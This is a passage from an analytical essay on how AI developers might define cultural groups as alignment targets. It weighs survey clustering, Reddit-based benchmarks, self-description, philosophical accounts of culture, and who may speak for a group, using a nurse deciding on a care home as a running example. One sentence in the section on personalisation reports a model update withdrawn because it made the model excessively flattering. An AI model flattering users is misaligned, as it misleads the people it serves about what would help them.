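Ward's method produces a complete tree, and the analyst chooses the number of groups by deciding where to cut it. This is difficult when people's values vary gradually, as the positions in the five-country survey appear to. If opinions follow a bell curve, with no distinct groups, an analyst who splits the curve in the middle still gets two "groups", and the difference between their averages accounts for 64% of the variation. Country accounts for far less of the variation in people's answers, but the comparison would be unfair because the analyst used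 those answers to form the groups. A better test is whether the groups predict answers to questions that were not used to form them.

### Stability and new users

Groups that change every year would make poor alignment targets. Obradovich and colleagues infer that their measure captures lasting differences, because Flanders and Donegal still resemble regions on the other side of fairly recent borders and Germany's old division is still visible. This is reasonable evidence that differences between places last, but researchers would need to measure the same people again to find out whether individuals stay in the same group.

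Even people whose values never change may switch groups because of measurement error. If scores on an opinion follow a bell curve and two measurements of it correlate at 0.8, about a fifth of people will fall on the other side of the middle the second time. The developer would then give them a different target for no good reason. Using positions instead of groups avoids this, because a small change in someone's score moves their target only a little.

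How a developer would place a new user depends on the method. With the Facebook clusters, the developer can only look up where the user lives, so location again determines membership. With several sets of consensus answers, the developer can compare the user's answers with each set. Suppose two camps disagree on a true-or-false question, and their members know 80% of their own camp's answers and guess the rest. Starting from even odds, one answer identifies the right camp with 90% probability, and a second answer pointing to the same camp raises this to about 99%. If members know only 30% of their camp's answers, two matching answers raise the probability to only about 78%. Questions on which the camps agree don't help place the user.

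The developer needs a series of choices from a user to find their position on value dimensions, and even seven choices per dimension leave a wide margin of error. The nurse's first message about her mother contains no such choices. The system could start from the middle of each dimension and adjust as she accepts or rejects its suggestions, or it could ask her a few questions first. But the questions that best separate the groups may be about religion or sexuality, which she might find strange when she has asked about care homes.

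## Communities people join or name for themselves

A developer could also use a participation rule, which defines a cultural group as the people who take part in a community with its own norms, such as a congregation, a hospital ward or an online forum. A self-description rule instead defines the group as the people who say they belong to it. Barth's account of ethnic groups combines self-description with recognition by others. Forum moderators can deny someone recognition as a member by banning them.

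### Guessing what a forum prefers

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) applies the participation rule to 6,919 Reddit communities, which are user-created forums on particular subjects. Lin and Wei see communities as a middle ground between a single target for everyone, which leaves out minorities' norms, and a target for each person, which takes many resources to build and needs more data than most users supply. They gave 17 models a profile of each community and asked which of about four real comments its members had voted highest. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 40%, compared with about 25% for guessing, though newer models may do better.

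Votes are an imperfect measure of what a community prefers. Reddit shows only the difference between a comment's upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei estimated both numbers using the upvote share for the whole post. They measured preference mainly by the estimated number of upvotes. By that measure, a comment with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes ranks far above one with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, although only 51% of voters upvoted the first and 67% upvoted the second. A comment that appears early and near the top of the page will probably collect more votes of both kinds.

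Lin and Wei also reversed the task, showing models how the votes were spread over the comments and asking which community had cast them. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy without the votes. It apparently recognised most communities by their subject matter, much as a reader could link an argument about spoilers to a gaming forum without knowing which side its members took.

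### Reactions to the news

*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested whether models can reproduce how online communities react to events. Its benchmark, CARE (Community-Aware Reaction Evaluation), covers English-language discussions of COVID-19 in 207 Reddit communities during 2020. The researchers kept posts that linked to a news article and had at least ten comments, then took at most one post per community per month, which left 2,194 posts. They used up to five of the most upvoted direct replies to each post as the community's reaction, for a total of 9,947 comments.

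Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wrote one comment per post under each of three conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5 then described the tone of every real and simulated comment with words such as "sarcastic" or "indignant". The researchers sorted these words into 141 groups of near-synonyms and into three attitudes (positive, negative, and neutral or mixed). In the table, "attitude" is how often the model's comment matched the attitude of the community's reaction, and "tone" is how often its tone matched that of at least one real comment. Each cell lists Gemini 2.5 Pro first, then Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

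| What the model received | Attitude | Tone | Share of sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 63% / 59% | 41% / 36% | 38% / 36% |
| Article and community's name | 62% / 63% | 40% / 42% | 31% / 29% |
| Also the community's description and instructions to reason first | 60% / 62% | 37% / 38% | 23% / 23% |

Over the whole year, information about the community helped the models better rank communities by how negative they were and by how varied their tone was. On individual posts, it helped Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a little and Gemini 2.5 Pro not at all. With the fullest instructions, both models were sarcastic about as often as real users (23%), but they didn't get better at choosing which articles to be sarcastic about.

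Wen and colleagues describe this as a collapse between the community level and the event level. Some of the contrast comes from averaging, since errors on individual posts partly cancel out in a community's yearly score. The models were also fairly close to the best result one could expect. When the researchers used the most upvoted real comment as the prediction, it matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time, even though it was part of the reaction they were trying to predict. A tone picked at random matched 40% of the time.

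The researchers also report that information about the community helped in some communities and hurt in others. Between the first condition and the last, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's tone score rose in 88 communities and fell in 88. But one would expect an even split if the information made no difference, and each community had only about 11 posts, so a single lucky comment could raise its score by 9 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose in 71 communities and fell in 103, which is harder to attribute to chance. These results do not establish that models serve particular communities worse than others.

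### Shared values or the habits of active users

A model that reproduced these comments perfectly might still misrepresent what a forum's members value. At most five comments represent the whole community on each post, and many members probably neither commented nor voted. Suppose 30% of a forum's members distrust a vaccine and are three times as likely to vote as the rest. They would cast 56% of the votes, and a minority's view would count as the forum's reaction. Neither CARE nor CommunityBench surveyed silent members, so the size of this error is unknown.

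Votes show what a forum rewards. Nearly a quarter of the real reactions in CARE were sarcastic, which probably has more to do with how people earn upvotes on Reddit than with what they believed about the pandemic. This is good evidence about a culture if culture means shared practice, and a system that drafts the nurse's forum announcements should then take it into account, but it is weak evidence if culture means shared values. Researchers could connect practice to values by giving a values questionnaire to a forum's members, including those who never post, and comparing their answers with the most upvoted comments.

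### How people describe their own culture

Applying the self-description rule requires asking people, which van Liemt and colleagues did in an online survey between September 2024 and January 2025. Cameroon had only 56 respondents, while the other 12 countries had between 302 and 533 each. The researchers call the sample nationally representative, but everyone in the Nigerian sample was under 35, and 55% of the American sample was between 18 and 24. They weighted the answers to correct for such imbalances, but weighting can't supply the missing views of Nigerians aged 35 or older.

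When asked what "culture" means, people generally described a mixture of language, traditions, beliefs and art. Europeans were more likely to mention music, literature and history, and Asians were more likely to mention ancestors and nation. People in Nigeria and Cameroon tended to describe a whole way of life. When respondents chose the three identities that mattered most, religion or tradition was among the three most common answers in every country except South Korea, where it narrowly missed the top three. In Italy the most common answer was education (60%), and in Japan it was the area where people live (53%). Only 11% of all respondents chose occupation, which predicted work-related values well in Taras and colleagues' data.

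The survey also asked which artefacts, practices and other attributes were most important. Respondents in Germany named Goethe and Cologne Cathedral, those in Brazil named samba and feijoada, and those in Nigeria named textiles and the New Yam festival. Such a list could help an image generator, but it would do little to help a chatbot answer a question about care homes.

The share of people who said some aspect of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. No country had a majority for yes, and in eight of the 13 more people said no than yes, though Van Liemt and colleagues call the result a significant global consensus. In every country, people who said yes mentioned religion, including prayers, symbols and sacred texts. Some in the United States and Germany named painful history, such as slavery or Hitler. The same thing could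 be both treasured and off limits. One Brazilian listed samba among the most important parts of the culture, while another objected to AI showing it commercially and out of context.

One respondent in the United Arab Emirates wrote that AI should never represent the pyramids and Egyptian monuments. The respondent was probably an Egyptian living there who took "your culture" to mean Egypt's, but the researchers counted the answer under the Emirates. They also propose regional "cultural configuration files", which would make a model more or less likely to refuse a request depending on the user's location. An Egyptian's wishes would then help set the rules in the Emirates but not in Egypt. The researchers acknowledge that national totals can erase minorities and create new stereotypes. They don't report asking people which culture they belonged to, which a developer would need to know to apply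 the self-description rule.

### Nation as one layer

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, would treat the Egyptian's country of residence as one layer of culture beside diasporic, transnational and local ties. They developed this proposal from a close reading of 20 benchmarks, which they sorted by what each treats as culture:

- **Knowledge:** facts about things like food, holidays and customs.
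- **Preference:** moral and social attitudes, usually taken from surveys or from the majority of annotators.
- **Dynamics:** how people express meaning in a particular situation, such as a story or a conversation.
- **Bias:** stereotypes about groups.

Most of the benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference. A table of their faults, which lists 21 benchmarks rather than 20, marks six for using nations as cultures. One of these, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. The table marks 20 of the 21 for relying on sites such as Reddit, X and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, male, urban and comfortable with technology. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the benchmarks by hand, so the counts don't describe the whole field, but they are a warning to anyone who hopes to avoid the problems of national data by using online communities instead.

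Under their proposal, developers would still use nation where it is informative, for example to meet legal requirements. They would also compare how people use concepts such as kinship or authority in law, religion, activism and everyday conversation, and ask communities which distinctions matter to them. For the nurse, German care law, the teaching at her mosque and conversations with relatives in Izmir would be separate sources. But AlKhamissi and colleagues don't explain how to weigh the layers when they conflict, and people often ask for advice because of such conflicts.

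### Communities that turn out to be countries

Yao and colleagues also want a level between universal and individual alignment. They argue that people learn their values in families, schools and religious traditions, and that good advice often depends on what others expect as well as on what the user prefers. They also argue that the community's values give a system a starting point when it knows little about a new user. The system should revise that starting point as it learns more and never use it to override what the user says.

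The communities in the Re³Culture dataset are China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so the argument for defining cultural groups as communities remains untested on any that cross borders. Describing oneself as a member counted towards admission, but participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models.

Their results provide some support for national targets. Data from another country gave a worse estimate of a community's values than data from a random part of the community itself. But on one values questionnaire, groups defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity within a country differed by 0.306 on average, not much less than the 0.354 between countries. Smaller samples exaggerate such differences, because by chance alone the averages of two random groups of 30 people differ more than twice as much as those of two groups of 150.

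Priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law and social justice (0.201 compared with 0.153), but much less on questions about personal life choices (0.115 compared with 0.361). The nurse's question could count as a personal choice or as a family matter, so a developer would have to classify it before knowing which priorities apply.

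Yao and colleagues asked participants to rank the values behind each answer, because people can agree for different reasons. For example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, the first for the sake of accuracy and the second for public order. A language model classified 95.3% of answers as consistent with the participant's ranking. When the researchers swapped the top two values, it still classified 84.5% as consistent, so many answers fit either order. The rankings were most similar among people from the same country answering questions on the same topic, which is modest evidence that a developer could reuse the rankings for related questions.

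### What the two rules cost

Both rules rely on self-selection, which can make a group look more united than the people it came from. Suppose 60% of people raised in a religious community think that children should care for their parents at home, and half of those who disagree stop calling themselves members. Support among the remaining members is then 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. The same happens on a forum when dissenters leave or moderators ban them. Self-selection is acceptable if the developer wants to know what current members think, but not if the target is meant to serve everyone with that background.

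Most people belong to several communities. Lin and Wei suggest modelling a person as the intersection of their communities. They fine-tuned a small model on their Reddit data, and it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model given only a description of the person. Some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. When they tested combinations of identities, they used categories such as religion and status rather than forums the respondents had joined, so the idea still needs a direct test. Self-description handles multiple memberships more easily, because people can say which community matters for a particular question, though their answer may depend on who is asking.

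Many people belong to no community that is visible online. Families, workplaces and congregations have norms but usually no votes to count. Even on Reddit, models were less accurate for communities with few subscribers. The nurse's mother, whose future is at stake, may never have posted anything. She could describe herself if asked, but an online survey would probably miss her.

Participation is also more intrusive than self-description. To apply it, a developer would have to link users to their accounts on other sites, and the forums someone uses can reveal an illness, a faith or a sexual orientation that they never mentioned to the system. With self-description, people choose what to disclose and can change it later, though the developer must still protect what they disclose. Van Liemt and colleagues also warn that someone could use their findings about what groups hold sacred to target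 disinformation.

### What each rule assigns to the nurse

Under the participation rule, the nurse belongs to her gaming forum, her mosque and her hospital ward, but only the forum is likely to have data that a developer can collect. As a moderator, she is probably one of its most active members, so its comments and votes may reflect her habits better than they reflect most members' habits. A target based on them could help her word an announcement about spoilers but would contain little about ageing parents. If the developer could also observe her mosque and her ward, it might find that their members would give her opposite advice about her mother.

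Under the self-description rule, a user's group depends on how she describes herself. She might call herself a Muslim from Izmir when she talks about her mother and a nurse from Cologne when she asks about night shifts. The system would still have to find out what people who describe themselves that way think, and surveys in Germany include few of them. If she also says that she disagrees with what people in Turkey expect of a daughter, the system should give that statement more weight than the name of her group.

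## Whether groups are the right unit and who may define them

If a user's own statement should outweigh the name of her group, a developer may wonder why the group should count at all. Surveys can answer the descriptive question of which grouping best predicts what people value, but not the moral question of which groupings deserve weight when a developer decides how a system should treat people.

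A grouping may predict people's views well without giving them a claim to their own alignment target. Suppose owners of a certain car agreed about care homes more than the residents of any country do. A developer could use car ownership to guess a user's views on care homes, but the owners would have no grounds for complaint if nobody built a target for them. Members of a small indigenous people may disagree about nearly everything and still have a claim as a group, for instance because a government once took their children away to stop them learning their language.

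Most philosophical work on the moral question concerns what states owe to cultural minorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) describes several arguments for giving minorities special support, including arguments from past injustice and fairness. The fairness argument is that a state can do without an official religion but has to run its schools and offices in some language, which gives native speakers an advantage. Similarly, a language model has to answer from some assumptions, and its training text supplies most of them. But a language model can't tax people or remove children from their families, so arguments about states don't automatically apply to it.

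### Cultures without sharp edges

In an essay from 2000, the philosopher Uma Narayan criticises the "package picture of cultures", in which each culture has clear boundaries, its own contents and an obvious list of members. She points out that the names of cultures have political histories. The ancient Greeks didn't think of themselves as part of Western culture, and the label "Indian culture" goes back to the unification of many territories as British India. The network Women Living Under Muslim Laws reprinted the essay as *Undoing the ‘package picture’ of cultures* (2004).

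What people count as part of a culture is political too. Narayan describes "selective labelling", in which powerful members of a group call some changes compatible with its culture and others a betrayal. In Sierra Leone, people gave up nearly all the initiation rites that once preceded female circumcision because they no longer had the time or money for them, but they kept the cutting itself as a crucial part of "preserving tradition".

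A developer can easily reproduce some members' judgments about which changes count as a loss of culture. A family in Izmir may start using smartphones and eating frozen dinners without anyone calling it a loss of Turkish culture, while some relatives say that using a care home is one. If the developer relies on those relatives as informants, they will build an alignment target in which care at home is essential to being Turkish.

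According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture*, the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib thinks that outsiders impose unity on a culture, while its participants know it through stories that they share but also dispute. On this view, the nurse's quarrel with a cousin about care homes is part of Turkish culture, not a departure from it. A target that reflected this would include the quarrel as well as the majority's answer. But if members may pick and choose among a culture's practices, it becomes hard to say who is a member, and a developer who wants to represent the quarrel still has to decide whose views to include.

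Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need a single culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he defends a way of life that draws on many cultures and warns that communities "do not come ready-packaged". His example is a San Franciscan of Irish descent who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food and practises Buddhist meditation without feeling that his identity suffers. Waldron accepts that people need stories and roles from some culture to make sense of their options, but sees no reason for them all to come from the same one. In *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* (2004), he adds the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that people who know how other societies live have learned to look critically at their own customs, so trying to return to unquestioned tradition would be inauthentic.

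These three arguments are about where boundaries come from and what they justify. They don't show that groupings are useless for prediction, and the survey evidence shows that national averages differ. Narayan expects disagreement within cultures and agreement across them, as between Western and Indian feminists, but both are compatible with modest differences in the averages. Her argument does count against inferring a moral boundary from a statistical one.

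### Two defences of distinct cultures

Will Kymlicka, a leading liberal defender of minority rights, replies that people need a shared culture to have meaningful choices. He calls this a societal culture, one that offers ways of life across education, work, religion, leisure and the economy. Quebec and most nations have one, but immigrant groups usually don't because they join an existing one. He answers Waldron that a foreign story or practice becomes a real option for people only after it has entered the shared vocabulary of their society. For example, a daughter can hardly consider a care home if nobody around her knows what one is.

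*Rethinking Culture* (Patten, 2011) agrees with Kymlicka that cultures matter but finds this reply unconvincing, arguing that people who share very little can still improvise a meaningful conversation if the situation gives them enough clues. Patten also objects that Kymlicka distinguishes a culture's lasting structure from its changing character without explaining how to identify the structure.

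Patten himself proposes defining a culture by what formed its members. People share a culture to the extent that they were shaped by the same institutions and practices, such as schools, media, a language and workplaces, and outsiders were shaped by different ones. They need not end up with the same beliefs, just as siblings respond differently to the same upbringing. Patten compares this to the way many biologists define a species, by an isolated line of descent instead of a list of traits.

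The same idea separates cultural change from cultural loss. Patten borrows the case of Misael, a famously good archer from the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon, who moves his family to the town of Boca Manu for its better school. His children will learn in Spanish from teachers who aren't Machiguenga, and will later work for bosses who aren't either. Patten thinks the culture is being lost, even if the children keep up their archery, because its members no longer control how the next generation grows up. Quebec's values, by contrast, changed dramatically during the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, but the culture continued because Quebecers still shaped how their children grew up.

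Patten argues that his account does not make every town and family a culture, because families and local institutions mostly pass on what the wider society teaches. He adds that an institution which treats boys and girls differently produces one culture with two roles, and that an influence has to be strong enough to matter morally. How strong it must be depends partly on what the inquirer wants to know.

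The political theorist William James Booth raised a different objection, that the account is circular because one must already know who a culture's members are to find out whether they control a school. Patten replies in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values* (2013) that members can be identified by their earlier socialisation. They are the people the culture has already shaped elsewhere, for example in their families, so no list of essential beliefs is necessary. This seems to answer the philosophical objection, but a developer would still have to classify the teachers by culture before classifying the pupils.

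### Testing the account on the nurse

Patten's account fits the nurse better than most membership rules do, because it allows a person to belong to several cultures at once and to different degrees. Her family and schools in Izmir shaped her, and a German hospital, the German language and German public life have shaped her since. Patten says that a Somali family who attend American schools, take jobs and watch American television are being socialised as Americans. He adds that a diplomat's child at a local school absorbs more of the local culture than one at a school full of other diplomats' children. By that standard, how far the nurse shares German culture depends on her age when she arrived and on the people she lives and works with. Her gaming forum probably hasn't shaped her enough to count.

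The account also allows for a kind of group that rules based on country or language tend to miss. Patten notes that the French and French-Canadian cultures of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, although by then they were different from each other. People of Turkish origin in Cologne might likewise continue the culture their parents brought without sharing the one that has since developed in Turkey. Whether they do depends on how far their families, mosques and associations shape children separately from the rest of German society, which researchers could investigate. Discrimination and segregated housing can add to the separation, whether or not anyone wants it.

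But Patten's account doesn't supply a target for alignment. He defends the idea of distinct cultures by detaching them from particular values, and an alignment target consists of values. Two sisters from the same house in Izmir share a culture about as fully as anyone can, yet they may disagree completely about care homes. Patten does expect a culture's institutions to produce certain preferences more often than another culture's would, but only surveys can show how much more often. His account can describe where the nurse belongs, but it gives no rule for choosing which of her cultures should guide the answer to her question. He designed it for disputes about minority rights, where the point is to protect schools and languages, and it seems better suited to those.

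Kymlicka's theory does address moral weight, though perhaps not well. He thinks immigrants chose to leave their original culture, so their new country owes them fair terms of integration but not separate institutions. A developer who followed him might start from German norms and make allowances for the nurse's religion. But the case for ranking groups this way is partly that no state could give hundreds of cultures their own courts and schools, whereas a model already trained on Turkish can answer in it with little extra work. The nurse's choice to move to Cologne is also a poor reason to give her advice that suits her less well.

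### Minorities within minorities

Any group with its own alignment target has members who disagree with that target. *Cultural Dissent*, a law article, gives examples such as Catholics who reject the Church's teaching on contraception and Pueblo Indians who call their leaders' rules sexist. One Pueblo rule denied membership to the children of women who married outside the group, but not to the children of men who did.

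In her 1999 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Susan Moller Okin argued that rights for a cultural group often strengthen the men who already run it, and that liberal states should not protect practices that deny women equal rights. Aligning an AI system with a group's values can also strengthen those men, even if nobody intends it. Suppose that 80% of the men and 40% of the women in a community think a daughter should give up her job to care for a parent. If there are equal numbers of men and women, 60% of the community agrees, and a system that follows the majority will advise daughters to resign even though most of the women disagree.

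Splitting the target by gender would fix this example but leave the general problem, because 40% of the women would then be in the minority. Presenting the whole range of views is better, but a dissenter would still see her own opinion presented as the unusual one.

Okin's critics don't deny that such harm occurs, but they object to the assumption that women stay in these groups only because they can't leave. Monique Deveaux studied customary marriage in South Africa, where women accepted some parts of the custom and wanted a say in changing others. In her view, outsiders should help such members to be heard instead of rejecting the culture on their behalf. For a developer, this means asking dissenters what they want to change, which is more informative than only recording that they disagree.

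Chandran Kukathas argues that if members of a group are free to leave, outsiders should respect their decision to stay. But leaving can be very hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some religious communities nobody owns personal property, and that others give members little education for life outside. In the 1970s, some Amish communities in the United States won the right to take their children out of school at 14. They had argued that children who stayed in school until 16 would be more likely to leave the community.

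A user can leave a cultural target much more easily, by contradicting the system or changing a setting. But she has to know that the system has applied one. A default also affects people who never think to question it, and if a school, an employer or a father controls the settings, she may not be able to change them. A system that shows users its assumptions about them would at least make leaving possible.

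Patten offers a more selective approach. He thinks cultures should be protected because people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the ends they value. That reason doesn't apply where protection would deny vulnerable members the same opportunity. Even an illiberal culture has a language, a cuisine and everyday customs worth continuing, so a state can oppose the oppressive norms and leave the rest alone. An AI system could similarly adopt a community's forms of address and religious references without adopting its rules about whom a daughter may marry. This approach is sensible, but it requires a standard for what counts as oppressive, and the group's own target can't provide one.

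### Who may speak for a group

Somebody has to say what a group's values are, and the most organised candidates are often the least representative. States have legal authority and, in democracies, elections, but they also have a record of acting against their own minorities. Turkey banned speaking Kurdish in public until 1991, and Swiss voters banned new minarets by referendum. An alignment target for "Turkish culture" approved by the Turkish government could well have left out Kurds. It is also unclear which government could speak for the nurse.

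Some minorities elect bodies to represent them. The Sami in Norway have a parliament, whose voters must consider themselves Sami and have a personal or family link to a Sami language. An elected body can negotiate with an AI developer, and voters can replace its members if they negotiate badly. However, before the first election someone has to decide who may vote, and the Pueblo case shows that such decisions can be unjust. Other groups, such as Muslim women in Germany and nurses, have no elected parliament.

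For such groups, a developer would probably turn to organisations, which are easy to find and keen to be consulted. DITIB, a large association of mosques based in Cologne, could speak knowledgeably about Ramadan. But it has close ties to the Turkish state's religious authority, and many Muslims in Germany belong to no association. Anne Phillips makes a related criticism of Patten's account, that the people who control a culture's institutions may not represent everyone those institutions shape. Courts made a similar mistake when they accepted culture as an excuse for violence against women, because they let the offenders interpret the culture and ignored what the victims would have said about it.

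A random sample avoids self-appointed leaders, because every member has the same chance of selection. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. Small groups need their own samples, which again require a rule for who counts as a member. Respondents also aren't accountable for the opinions they give, and can't be voted out if the resulting alignment target turns out badly.

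The last possibility is that each member speaks only for herself. The nurse is the best authority on what she values. She has less authority on what her mother wants, and none to decide whether an image generator may depict a ritual that other people hold sacred.

The right spokesperson seems to depend on the decision. A random sample is the best source on what members of a group think, and developers who ask an organisation instead are using it for the task it does worst. A body that members can remove from office has a better claim than a sample to give or refuse permission for something they hold in common. A person should speak for herself about her own life.

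### Common rules for everyone

If it is this hard to define groups and find their representatives, a developer might prefer to treat all users by the same principles. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) is the best-known philosophical case for looking for such principles. Gabriel doesn't think that developers should work out the true morality and build it in, because people reasonably disagree about morality and would object to having someone else's imposed on them. The task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He considers three ways of doing this:

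- **Overlapping consensus:** find principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as basic human rights.
- **A veil of ignorance:** ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society or their own moral beliefs, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls.
- **Social choice:** combine people's actual views through voting or another formal procedure.

Human rights forbid the nurse to force her mother into a home or to neglect her, but they allow both of the options she is considering. Behind a veil of ignorance, people wouldn't know whether they were the daughter or the mother, or whether they were Turkish or German. They would probably want the system to ask what the mother wants and to avoid guessing the family's values from a name. A common rule like this can still lead to different advice for different families. Voting could settle more questions,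 but large populations would outvote small ones, and the choice of voting rule can change the winner.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling object both to aligning systems with users' intentions and to general formulas such as "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither approach shows that a system's behaviour is justifiable to everyone it affects. They propose aligning systems with principles that come from fair processes. Their concern for everyone affected is a good reason not to let a user's group decide everything, since a decision about a care home affects the mother as much as the daughter.

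Rules shared across cultures fail mostly because they cover too little or include more than people agree on. A full moral doctrine favours one culture, as *Positive Alignment* warns, while a bare minimum like the one in *Position* leaves most questions to whatever values are in the training data.

### Adapting to each person

The other alternative is to skip groups and learn what each user wants. Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale (2024) assess this approach in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*. A personalised system can be more useful, give people more control and serve those whose views an average leaves out. If the nurse were devout about fasting but unsentimental about care homes, the system could learn both views without treating the combination as an anomaly. The risks include loss of privacy,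 overreliance on the system and greater polarisation, as users hear more of what they already believe. Kirk and her co-authors therefore want limits on personalisation. In an earlier version of the argument, they proposed that laws set the outer limits, providers add their own if they wish, and users choose freely within both.

This answers most of Narayan's and Okin's worries, because nobody has to say what Turkish culture is and no majority decides for a dissenter. But it creates a different problem, because a person's preferences aren't always a good guide to what would help her. A good family adviser sometimes tells people what they would rather not hear, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that preferences are the wrong target even when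 a system measures them perfectly. They would align a system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the role negotiate those standards.

Personalisation is also limited by how little a system knows about a new user. It has to start from some group or average, as Yao and colleagues accept. Whether current models can then move away from that starting point is uncertain, since giving GPT-5.1 a person's real opinions made its output more stereotyped in a small test by Zhong and colleagues.

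### What individuals can't protect alone

Adapting to each user separately can erode goods that depend on many people. Misael acted sensibly for his children, but if enough families do the same, there will be no Machiguenga setting left for anyone to choose. Charles Taylor makes a similar argument about French in Quebec. He regards a language as a collective good that has value beyond its usefulness to individual speakers and needs future speakers to survive.

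Romansh, for example, is a national language of Switzerland, although less than 1% of the population speaks it. If a system offers each speaker whichever language works best, many will choose German, because models are trained on far more of it. Each choice is reasonable, but together they reduce the use of Romansh. Romansh speakers as a group therefore have a claim that neither a universal minimum nor personalisation captures. An accountable Romansh body could ask developers to support the language properly and offer it first where people speak it. Speakers would not have to adopt any particular values and could still switch to German.

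This reasoning is much weaker for the nurse's question, because no language dies out when a woman chooses a care home. Some people in Izmir might object that care at home will also disappear if enough daughters decide against it. They may be right about that, but keeping the custom alive would require particular women to give up their working lives, so a developer should find out whether those women are among the people asking for its protection.
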